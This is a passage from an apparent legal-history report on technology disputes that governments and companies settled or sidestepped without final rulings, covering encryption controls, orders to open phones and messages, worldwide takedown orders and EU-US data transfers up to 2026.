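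Junger settled to avoid risking his appeal victory, according to his own account in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*. Bernstein then challenged the new rules. McCullagh (2003) reported that a judge dismissed Bernstein's case in October 2003, after the government had promised not to enforce parts of the rules.

The dispute over source code is a clear example of a bypass. The new rules removed the licence that Karn, Bernstein and Junger had objected to, and nobody decided whether the Constitution had allowed the government to require it. *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in four states on whether source code is speech, but *Bernstein*, which went further and struck down the licensing scheme, is not binding precedent. Diffie and Landau thought even the duty to send an email might be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government did not lift that duty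 for most published code until 2021.

A legal question that a government has bypassed can return if the government wants the power back. In 2015 the company Defense Distributed sued the State Department, which was using the same munitions list to keep computer files for 3D-printed guns off the internet. As in the encryption cases, the plaintiff argued that the files were speech, and the government ended the case without a final ruling, this time by settling in 2018.

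The lawsuits were probably not the main reason for the change of 2000. Diffie and Landau mention the risk of losing in the Supreme Court, but they give more weight to the growth of internet commerce and to open-source software, which was written by loose groups of programmers in many countries and was hard for any government to control. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and by acting first the administration kept the power to set the rules. The scope of the new rules also suggests that the lawsuits were not the main reason, since the rules freed mass-market commercial products that none of the three men had sued over.

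### France and the Wassenaar Arrangement

France restricted the use of encryption at home as well as its export. French law had long treated encryption as war material, and a 1990 statute still required official permission for most serious private use. In 1996 parliament offered easier terms to users who left their keys with an approved third party. The prime minister, Lionel Jospin, abandoned that policy in January 1999. Decrees that March freed the use of keys of up to 128 bits, and a 2004 statute removed the remaining limits on use, all without a French court forcing the change.

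Exporting countries coordinated their rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced a Cold War committee of American allies and had 33 members by the late 1990s. The members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides whether to license a sale. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the others to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits. Denmark had no controls of its own at the time.

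The deal did not last long. A report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended most controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. The United States matched this within weeks to keep its exporters competitive, and in December the Wassenaar members removed the 64-bit limit for mass-market products. Encryption is still on the Wassenaar list, with broad exemptions for consumer products.

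On encryption, governments had a common list, but it was not binding and no court interpreted it. Commercial competition did more than the list to align their rules.

### Orders to open phones and messages

Strong encryption then spread to ordinary phones and messaging services, and police began asking courts to make companies help them get around it. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses.

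On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge in California, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple refused. Citing *Junger*, its lawyers argued, among other things, that the government could not compel it to write code because code is speech. On 29 February another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, refused the government a similar order in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so.

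The differences in the facts make the disagreement look more real. The government asked for less in Brooklyn, where the phone ran an older operating system that Apple could get past without writing new software, and still lost. But Pym had issued her order before hearing from Apple and might have changed her mind.

The day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a postponement, and a week later it told Pym that it had opened the phone with outside help. She cancelled the order. In April prosecutors dropped their appeal in Brooklyn because someone had given them the passcode. Senators circulated a bill that would have required companies to help, but Congress did not pass it. Neither case produced a ruling on appeal about whether courts can use the 1789 statute to make a company defeat its own security.

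The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a convention that now binds 46 countries, has ruled on a government order to help decrypt messages. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to hand over information for decrypting the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do this without weakening the protection of everyone who used its end-to-end encrypted chats. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, challenged the order in the Russian courts, lost, and then complained to the European court.

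In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled that Russia had violated the right to private life. The court objected to Russia's requirement that companies store everyone's messages and to the security service's nearly unchecked access to them. It also held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if it meant weakening encryption for all users, and it pointed to other ways of investigating suspects, such as seizing a device.

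The ruling had no visible effect in Russia, which had left the convention in September 2022 and refuses to carry out such judgments. It matters more for the countries that stayed, but a government with better safeguards than Russia's could argue that its orders are different, and the court did not say how much weight it gave each of the three objections.

In 2015 and 2016, lower-court judges in Brazil ordered telephone companies to block WhatsApp nationwide after it failed to hand over messages for criminal investigations. Higher courts lifted each block within a day or so. In May 2020, two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court voted against letting judges block a service for using encryption that it cannot undo. A third justice then asked for more time, and five years later the court still had not issued a final judgment.

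India issued narrower rules in February 2021, which require a large messaging service to be able to identify who first sent a given message if a court or the government orders it to. The government says this does not require reading messages, but WhatsApp says it would have to keep a trace of every message because nobody knows in advance which one an official will ask about. WhatsApp sued in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. The court had not ruled three years later, when WhatsApp's lawyer told the judges that the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

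### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to keep the ability to help with investigations. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for online storage that keeps the encryption keys on the user's devices, so Apple cannot open the files even when a judge approves a request. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate complaint that the group, Liberty and two others filed in March.

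The British government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed a second claim in July 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The tribunal does not say publicly what had changed. The new order may have replaced the first, which would fit the dates.

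On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The judges did not think confirming it would tell Britain's adversaries anything they could not find elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). A government spokesperson then acknowledged the notice and said that it only required Apple to maintain the help it had given police for years.

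The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. It had planned to hear the campaigners' case in December 2026, but the parties now expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. British courts must take account of Strasbourg rulings, so *Podchasov* will probably be central to the argument. Apple or the campaigners could also take the case to Strasbourg if they lose, whereas the American phone cases have no route to a shared court.

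### Why so few of these cases reach a ruling

Secrecy keeps some disputes out of court and slows others. The tribunal held its September 2026 hearing in three parts: one in public, one without the campaigners, and one without the campaigners or Apple. It issued three judgments and published one. Two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress. Secrecy also makes these disputes impossible to count, because there is no judgment when a company quietly complies with an order.

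Governments can also end a case that they might lose. The American government did this in a source code case in 2000, and in 2016 it dropped both of its attempts to compel Apple's help once it had another way into the phones. This is not improper, since a court should not order help that the police no longer need, but it leaves the legal question for a later case. The British government has the same choice. Martin notes that the tribunal mentioned withdrawing or settling as an alternative to confirming a notice.

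Companies can withdraw a disputed feature before a court rules on it, or threaten to. Apple appears to have complied with its first notice by removing the setting from Britain, and users elsewhere could still turn it on in late November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). In the 1990s, most companies couldn't afford to make a separate version for each market. Apple can now switch off one feature in one country, so differing national rules cost it less than they would have cost a software company in 1995.

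### Did commerce settle the question?

On one reading of this history, commerce forced governments to accept the free use of strong encryption. The export controls fit this reading well, since France, the European Union and the United States all loosened their rules between January 1999 and July 2000 without a final court ruling requiring it. European data protection law now lists encryption among the measures companies should consider to protect personal data.

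The other reading is that the dispute moved from export to access. The evidence favours this reading, although the demand for access began while export controls were still in force. In 1993 the American government promoted an encryption standard called Clipper that let federal agencies keep a copy of every key. Few customers wanted it. In 1996 the government offered easier exports to companies that promised to build in key recovery. The rules of 2000 ended its use of export licences for this purpose, but governments still wanted to be able to read messages.

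Commercial pressure is also less reliable against government demands for access to encrypted data than it was against export controls. American companies lost sales worldwide because of export controls, so a whole industry lobbied against them. Apple loses much less business when a notice makes it withdraw an optional setting in one country, and the users who lose the setting are harder to organise. Britain seems to have shifted in 2025 because the American government objected to a demand that reached Americans' data. Britain could answer that objection by limiting its demand to British users, and whether they could use the setting would still depend on a tribunal that has yet to hear the main argument.

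## Court orders with worldwide effect: Yahoo, Google and search results, 2000–2026

Apple could respond to a British order by switching off one feature for British users. In 2000 Yahoo told a judge in Paris that a website couldn't limit a change to one country in this way. Anyone with an internet connection can open a web page stored in any country, unless the page's owner blocks them. Suppose a page is lawful in California and criminal in France. A French judge who has it taken down, or an American judge who protects it everywhere, decides what people in both places can read. Territoriality doesn't help much, because the page is arguably in both countries at once.

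### The order from Paris

In April 2000 the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA), a French campaign group, complained to Yahoo that people were selling Nazi objects on its auction site. Displaying such objects is an offence under the French Penal Code. Yahoo's French site followed French law, but the auctions were on yahoo.com, an English-language site that ran on servers in California and that anyone in France could visit. LICRA gave Yahoo eight days to act but sued after five.

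On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo replied that it had no way to tell who was in France, so Gomez consulted three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces their report, which explains how filtering by location works. Every packet of data carries the sender's IP address, a number that identifies a connection. Access providers receive these addresses in blocks, so a website can look up a visitor's address in a database, find the provider and infer the country.

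The method missed many French users because about a fifth of connections in France went through providers whose addresses did not look French. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. The experts estimated that Yahoo could correctly identify about 70 per cent of French users. Two of them thought that asking the rest to declare their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90 per cent. Cerf objected that people could lie and that many would resent the question.

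Gomez was not persuaded by Yahoo's claim that it could not comply, since the company was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. He added that Yahoo could check delivery addresses. On 20 November he gave it three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,300) for each day it failed to do so.

### Yahoo changes its policy and sues anyway

Yahoo resolved most of the dispute itself in early January 2001, when it announced that it would stop carrying auctions of Nazi and other hate-related items anywhere in the world. LICRA had asked only for a block in France, and a representative of the group said in News On 6's *Yahoo! To Ban Nazi Artifacts* (2001) that the decision went "beyond what we could have hoped for".

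Yahoo denied that it was obeying the court. A Yahoo producer said the order had only raised awareness inside the company and sped up the decision, according to CBS News' *Nazi Items To Be Thrown Off Yahoo!*. The timing makes that hard to believe entirely, but there was also pressure in the United States. Yahoo's rival eBay had been blocking such sales only in the four countries that outlawed them, which shows that blocking by country was feasible. In May 2001, eBay also switched to a worldwide ban after criticism from the Simon Wiesenthal Center in California, according to *eBay Bans All Hate Item Auctions*.

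Yahoo had meanwhile asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable. Judge Jeremy Fogel did so in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2001), holding that the First Amendment ruled out enforcement. He accepted that France could decide what speech to allow within its borders, but he did not think another country could regulate what an American resident says in the United States just because people abroad can read it. He pointed out that China could use the same argument to enforce its restrictions on religious expression.

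The Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), where six of eleven judges voted to dismiss the case, for two unrelated reasons. Three thought that the California court had no power over the French groups. The other three thought the case was premature, because Yahoo's new policy might already satisfy the judge in Paris and Yahoo could not name anything it was holding back from doing. The remaining five would have decided the case.

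Judge William Fletcher, writing for the three judges who found the case premature, made two points that matter for later disputes. The first was that American courts do not enforce foreign fines, regardless of the First Amendment, so Yahoo was very unlikely to have to pay in the United States. The second was that the French order covered only users in France. Fletcher wrote that if it had required Yahoo to block Americans, this would have been "a different and much easier case".

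So the parties mostly bypassed the split. Yahoo still allowed copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins, but LICRA considered Yahoo's compliance substantial and never went back to collect the penalty.

### Canada orders Google to remove results everywhere

Fletcher's easier case came up in Canada. Tomlinson (2017) recounts in *Case Law, Canada* that Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of selling counterfeit versions of its product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. In 2014 a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's sites from its results worldwide.

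The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two. Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction* quotes the majority's remark that the internet "has no borders - its natural habitat is global". An order limited to Canada would have left Datalink free to keep selling elsewhere. The majority doubted that any country would object to the removal of sites selling unlawful goods, and told Google to return to the court in British Columbia if compliance would break a foreign law. The dissenters objected that Google had done nothing wrong, that the supposedly temporary order was in practice permanent, and that nobody had shown it to be effective.

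Google instead asked a court in California to block enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Judge Edward Davila did so in November 2017, relying on a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for what other people publish. Equustek did not appear, and Davila made the ruling permanent in December. Google then cited that ruling when it asked the British Columbia court to lift or narrow the Canadian order. The judge there refused in April 2018, reasoning that American law allowed Google to list Datalink's sites but did not require it to.

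Google could not have obeyed both countries if one had required what the other prohibited, but it could follow the stricter rule here because Canada prohibited what the United States merely permitted. When a worldwide order creates this kind of conflict, the stricter court tends to get its way in practice, provided the company has business in that country that it wants to protect. Both judgments stand, so the split remains, though Equustek had little reason to care about losing in California.

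The best argument against worldwide orders is that the same logic could justify censorship. Few people defend counterfeit devices, but a government that bans criticism of its leaders could equally say that American law does not require anyone to list that criticism in search results.

### The right to have search results removed

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to pay his social security debts. More than a decade later, Google searches for his name still returned links to the notices. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that EU data protection law can require a search engine to remove such links from the results of searches for a person's name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but not when the public has a special reason to know,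 for example because the person is a politician.

In January 2017, Japan's Supreme Court ruled against a man who wanted Google to remove reports of his arrest for paying for sex with a minor. A lower court had accepted a "right to be forgotten", but the Supreme Court didn't use the phrase. It held that a search engine must remove a result only if the interest in privacy clearly outweighs the reasons for showing it. A Japanese applicant would therefore lose a close case that a European would probably win. American law has no general right to have search results removed on privacy grounds.

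European regulators then had to decide how far a removal should reach. At first Google removed links only from its European sites, so a user in Paris could find them by switching to google.com. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, demanded that Google remove them from every version of its search engine. It rejected Google's later offer to hide the links from anyone who appeared to be in the applicant's country, and fined the company €100,000 in 2016.

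In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU ruled that EU law does not require search engines to remove links worldwide. The court accepted that a link seen abroad can harm someone in Europe and that the EU legislature could require worldwide removal. But it noted that many countries have no right to have links removed or balance privacy against access to information differently, and it found nothing in the legislation to show that lawmakers intended to override those countries' choices. Google had to remove the links for searches from all EU countries and take measures that prevent or "seriously discourage" people there from reaching them.

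The case note *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* observes that many people saw this as a victory for Google. The victory was incomplete, because the judges added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either, and that a national authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own national standards. Nine days later the CJEU ruled similarly in a defamation case that an Austrian politician had brought against Facebook over an insulting post. It held that the EU's directive on online services did not stop Austrian courts from ordering the post's removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. In March 2020 France's highest administrative court cancelled the CNIL's fine against Google, because no French statute had given the CNIL power to order removal worldwide.

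Canada has moved towards the European position without settling the matter. In 2023 the Federal Court of Appeal held that the federal privacy statute covers Google's search engine. In August 2025 the privacy commissioner concluded that people have a limited right to removal, and recommended that Google stop showing articles about a dropped criminal charge in searches for the accused person's name. Google declined, and the commissioner could not order it to comply. Quebec has had its own statutory right to removal since 2023.

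### A stabbing video in Sydney

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed service in Sydney. According to *Global content orders* (2024), Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok cooperated with Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, to remove the footage. Meta removed it after receiving a formal notice. X received a notice covering 65 posts and hid them only from users with Australian IP addresses.

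The regulator argued that this was not enough because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another computer, often abroad, so a user in Sydney can appear to be in Singapore. The Online Safety Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to make the posts inaccessible to people in Australia, and both sides accepted that only worldwide removal would keep the posts from everyone there.

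In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Judge Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia first granted a temporary order to hide the posts from everyone, but refused to extend it on 13 May. He agreed with the regulator that VPN users in Australia counted as people in Australia. He still thought it unreasonable to make X remove the posts worldwide, because an Australian official would then decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. Parliament would have had to grant such a power clearly. Both sides' experts agreed that no American court would enforce the order.

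This looks like the opposite of *Equustek*, where a national block that people could get around justified a worldwide order, but the decisions may conflict less than they seem to. Kennett was interpreting the words "reasonable steps" in a statute, while the Canadian judges were using a general power to make their orders effective. The material also differed, and other countries are more likely to want access to news footage than to counterfeit devices.

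No higher court ruled on Kennett's view. The regulator, eSafety, dropped the court case in June 2024 to focus on X's challenge in a tribunal, which the two sides later ended by agreement. eSafety said it preferred to wait for a review of the statute. Australia can still penalise X over demands that do not affect users elsewhere. In May 2026 the Federal Court, with X's consent, ordered X to pay A$650,000 for not fully answering an earlier eSafety notice requiring it to report information.

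### How much leakage a court will accept

Filtering is probably more accurate now than in 2000, when the experts Gomez consulted estimated its accuracy at 70 per cent, but anyone can still get around it with a cheap VPN. Conflicting rules can coexist only if judges tolerate some evasion. The CJEU does, since it requires only that filtering seriously discourage users from reaching the blocked material. Gomez did too. He ordered Yahoo to filter after hearing that perhaps one French user in ten would get through.

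Filtering also removes much of the pressure to agree. The makers of player-piano rolls needed legislators to settle what they owed composers. Google can apply European rules to searches from Madrid and American rules to searches from Chicago, so it has little reason to ask for either set of rules to change. The disagreement over search results has lasted since 2014 partly because it causes Google and its users so little trouble.

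### What can be divided by country

A search engine or an auction site can easily show different content in different countries because it builds a page for each visitor and can leave out items. This compromise works best when the harm also depends on where the viewer is. For example, the French law on Nazi objects protects public order in France, which an auction seen only in Ohio barely affects.

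Blocking content in only one country works badly when the content harms the complainant wherever people see it. Equustek lost sales wherever Datalink found buyers. In 2025 a tribunal in British Columbia fined X C$100,000 over an intimate image of a woman that someone had posted without her consent. X had hidden the image in Canada, but she had as much reason to fear viewers in other countries. The tribunal had ordered X to remove the image, and X disputed that a provincial body could decide what people elsewhere see.

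Filtering is also less useful when the disputed act happens before anyone requests a page. A company can hide a search result in one country, but blocking access there cannot undo the transfer of personal data to a foreign server or the copying done to train an AI model in the United States. German courts have begun to examine such copying.

A company may keep one worldwide policy even when it could vary its product by country. Yahoo could have filtered out most French users, but it banned auctions of Nazi memorabilia everywhere. Companies later extended EU rules to customers elsewhere in much the same way, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Yahoo gave up little, because the auctions brought in little money and a lot of bad publicity. Google would lose more by applying the European right to be forgotten to searches worldwide, and it spent years in court to avoid doing so.

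## Data protection: transfers to the United States and the spread of European law, 1995–2026

When a French customer's records are stored on a server in Virginia, American law determines which officials may read them. For this reason, EU law has restricted the export of personal data since 1995, and European judges have had to decide whether American law protects the data well enough. They have struck down two schemes based on the assumption that it did. Over the same period, dozens of legislatures outside Europe passed similar statutes without any court requiring them to.

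### A general right and a patchwork of statutes

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data and requires an independent authority to enforce it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive in May 2018, applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, from banks to tennis clubs.

The US Congress has passed separate privacy statutes for different kinds of data, such as medical records, credit reports, data about young children and video rental records. Companies not covered by these statutes answer mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has never had an express mandate to protect personal data (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*).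 Some states have general privacy statutes, which their attorneys general enforce.

An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. Without one, most exporters rely on standard contractual clauses, terms drafted by the Commission in which the recipient promises to respect European rules. Because these clauses bind only the companies that sign them, they do not restrict intelligence agencies.

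The United States had no general statute that the Commission could find adequate, so the two sides created Safe Harbour, a scheme that American companies could join individually. The Commission approved it in July 2000. Each company that joined made a public promise to follow a list of privacy principles, and the FTC could treat a breach of that promise as deception. National security requirements overrode the principles.

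### *Schrems I* and *Schrems II*

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked documents about how the agency obtained data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection commissioner about Facebook, which ran its European business from Dublin and sent users' data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbour adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which made a preliminary reference.

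The CJEU annulled Safe Harbour in October 2015. It held that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's own. It reasoned that a law violates the essence of the right to private life if it gives officials general access to the content of people's communications, and the essence of the right to a court if it offers people no legal remedy. The court annulled the decision because the Commission had never established that American law was adequate. The judges themselves did not find that American law had either fault.

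The Americans responded mostly with assurances. They described in writing the limits that President Obama had set in 2014 on the use of data collected in bulk, and created an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Congress gave citizens of approved countries some rights under the Privacy Act of 1974. It did not change Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets officials compel American technology companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year, but not each target. The Commission accepted the package, called Privacy Shield, in July 2016.

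Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint, and in July 2020 the CJEU invalidated Privacy Shield too. This time the court examined American law itself, and found that Section 702 and a related executive order did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce the limits in court. It held that the Ombudsperson was no substitute for a court, because that official reported to the Secretary of State and could not bind the intelligence agencies. Standard contractual clauses remained valid, but exporters now had to check whether the destination country's law allowed the recipient to comply with them.

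President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to a listed objective. The attorney general then set up a Data Protection Review Court by regulation. A European complains first to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and can then appeal to three judges from outside the government, who can order the intelligence agencies to delete data. The court tells the complainant only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which, so the complainant never learns whether they were under surveillance.

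On the strength of these changes the Commission approved the current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

| Scheme | Fate | Main objection | What the US changed afterwards | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour (2000) | Annulled in 2015 | The Commission had not established that US law limited surveillance or offered a remedy | Written assurances, an Ombudsperson, some Privacy Act rights | Section 702 |
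| Privacy Shield (2016) | Annulled in 2020 | Surveillance beyond what was strictly necessary, and no independent body with binding powers | An executive order on proportionality and a review court | Section 702, and the limits on suing in ordinary courts |
| Data Privacy Framework (2023) | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending | None accepted so far | | |

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again in 2024, when it widened the range of companies that officials can compel to help. So the two judgments changed how the President instructs the agencies but did not lead Congress to narrow the agencies' powers.

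Companies kept sending data to the United States when no scheme was in force, mostly under standard clauses. The Irish authority eventually decided that Facebook's clauses were inadequate. In May 2023 it fined the parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers within about five months. The new adequacy decision came two months later, so Meta never had to stop the transfers.

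### Where the courts disagree

Most of the time only the European court was answering the question, but the two sides' highest courts did take opposite views on what people must show to challenge surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not challenge Section 702, because they could not prove that the government had intercepted or was about to intercept their communications. People rarely have such proof when surveillance is secret. The CJEU does not require people to show that an interference with their privacy has harmed them, and it insists that they have an effective remedy.

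A complainant to the review court need not show that any agency has read their data, so the American rule in *Clapper* on who may sue does not apply there. The procedure is open only to people whose data came from approved countries, and the rule itself has not changed.

Defenders of the American position fairly complain that the CJEU examines American agencies more closely than European ones. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the court has little say over what French or German agencies intercept directly. In October 2020 it narrowed the gap by applying EU law to surveillance that governments carry out through telephone and internet companies, but did not close it.

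### *Latombe* and the appeal

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision and lost in September 2025. The judges found the review court independent enough because the attorney general can dismiss its members only for cause and may not interfere in their work. They also held that *Schrems II* does not require advance authorisation for bulk collection if a court can review it afterwards.

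Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out four grounds:

1. The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent.
2. An executive regulation created it, so it is not a tribunal "previously established by law".
3. Bulk collection needs prior authorisation from an independent body, as the European Court of Human Rights required of Britain in 2021.
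4. The President can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

On the second ground, the General Court held that the text must contain enough safeguards, whatever its legal form. The ground looks strong to an outsider because a later president can quickly revoke an executive order. On the third ground, eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* notes that the judges did not apply the British case because it concerned a different context and stage of surveillance.

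The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). By then, more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the Data Privacy Framework.

### The watchdog without a quorum

Biden's executive order also provides for several layers of oversight, which eucrim lists in its account of the ruling. They include inspectors general, congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member American agency that reports on counterterrorism programmes.

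By the time the General Court ruled, the board could barely function. President Trump had removed three of its members early in 2025. This left one member and no quorum, according to midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025 (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit suspended that order within weeks. The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) discussed it in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

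The General Court could disregard all this because it assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) criticises that as a departure from earlier CJEU rulings, which took later events into account. The difference may come from the type of case. Schrems's cases were preliminary references from national courts, whereas Latombe challenged the adequacy decision directly, and EU courts normally judge a direct challenge on the facts at the date of adoption. If the Court of Justice accepts the 2023 date, the decision could survive Latombe's appeal and still be declared invalid in a later case referred by a national court.

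Such a case may be coming. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The 2023 adequacy decision had expressly relied on the rule that he could not. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called for the decision's withdrawal. A month later, in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) wrote on behalf of the EU's data protection authorities to ask the Commission to assess the consequences.

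Officials on both sides are calmer. An American official told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. A Commission official added, as Duball reports it, that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That point is reasonable, because both *Schrems* judgments were based on concerns about surveillance. But the Charter also requires independent oversight of companies, and courts could extend the reasoning in *Slaughter* to the bodies that oversee surveillance. They might not extend it to the oversight board, which writes reports and gives advice, because the Supreme Court stressed the FTC's power to make rules and punish companies.

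Dvoretzky and colleagues see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court of Justice will strike down the decision, and they expect Latombe's appeal to give it the chance. The appeal may offer less of a chance than they suggest, because none of Latombe's four grounds concerns the FTC and an appeal of this kind is confined to points of law. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

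Section 702 has become harder to assess from Europe. The American surveillance court renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, and the government should have published the ruling by 13 September. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had not done so by late November, although a senator says the court found major compliance problems. Congress is deciding whether to renew the statute again.

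In the terms used for the earlier disputes, governments have bypassed this split three times but never closed it. Each new scheme let companies keep transferring data to the United States before Congress had changed the disputed surveillance powers.

### Imitation without a court order

Elsewhere European law has spread quickly. The Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf listed 120 countries with data protection laws in 2017 and 172 in early 2025. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, using its own criteria, counted 144 in January 2025. Many of the newer statutes share the GDPR's main features, such as a list of permitted reasons for using personal data, a right to see and correct data about oneself, and a dedicated regulator.

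India took a longer route, which began in court. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity scheme. The government replied that the constitution contained no general right to privacy, citing Supreme Court rulings from the 1950s and 1960s by benches of eight and six judges. Only a larger bench could overrule them, so nine judges heard the question. In August 2017 all nine held that privacy is a fundamental right. They discussed American, British, Canadian, South African and European cases at length as persuasive authority, but based the right on the Indian constitution's guarantees of life and liberty.

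The judgment's leading opinion urged the government to write a data protection law. A committee under another retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, produced a draft in 2018 that borrowed heavily from the GDPR. The government introduced a bill in 2019, withdrew it in 2022 and started again. Parliament passed a much shorter statute in August 2023, six years after the ruling. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties.

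The Indian Act requires consent or another lawful ground and sets fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but it departs from the European model where the government's own interests are involved. Although judges had established the right to privacy, politicians decided how far it would bind the state. Under the Act, ministers can exempt any state agency on grounds such as security or public order, and the government appoints the members of the board that enforces it. Data may go to any country that the government has not restricted, which reverses the European approach.

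### The Brussels Effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a book in 2020. It explains how EU rules can spread even if no other government agrees to them. Bradford gives five conditions:

1. **Market size.** Companies must want the EU's roughly 450 million consumers too much to leave.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The EU must have the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish those who break them. GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.
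3. **Stringent standards.** The EU must choose stricter rules than other large markets do, since a company that obeys the strictest rule usually satisfies the others as well.
4. **Inelastic targets.** The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Investors can shift money to another country to avoid a tax, but a shopper in Madrid stays in Madrid, and the GDPR protects that shopper wherever the seller is based.
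5. **Non-divisibility.** It must be cheaper, or technically easier, for the company to follow one standard everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe.

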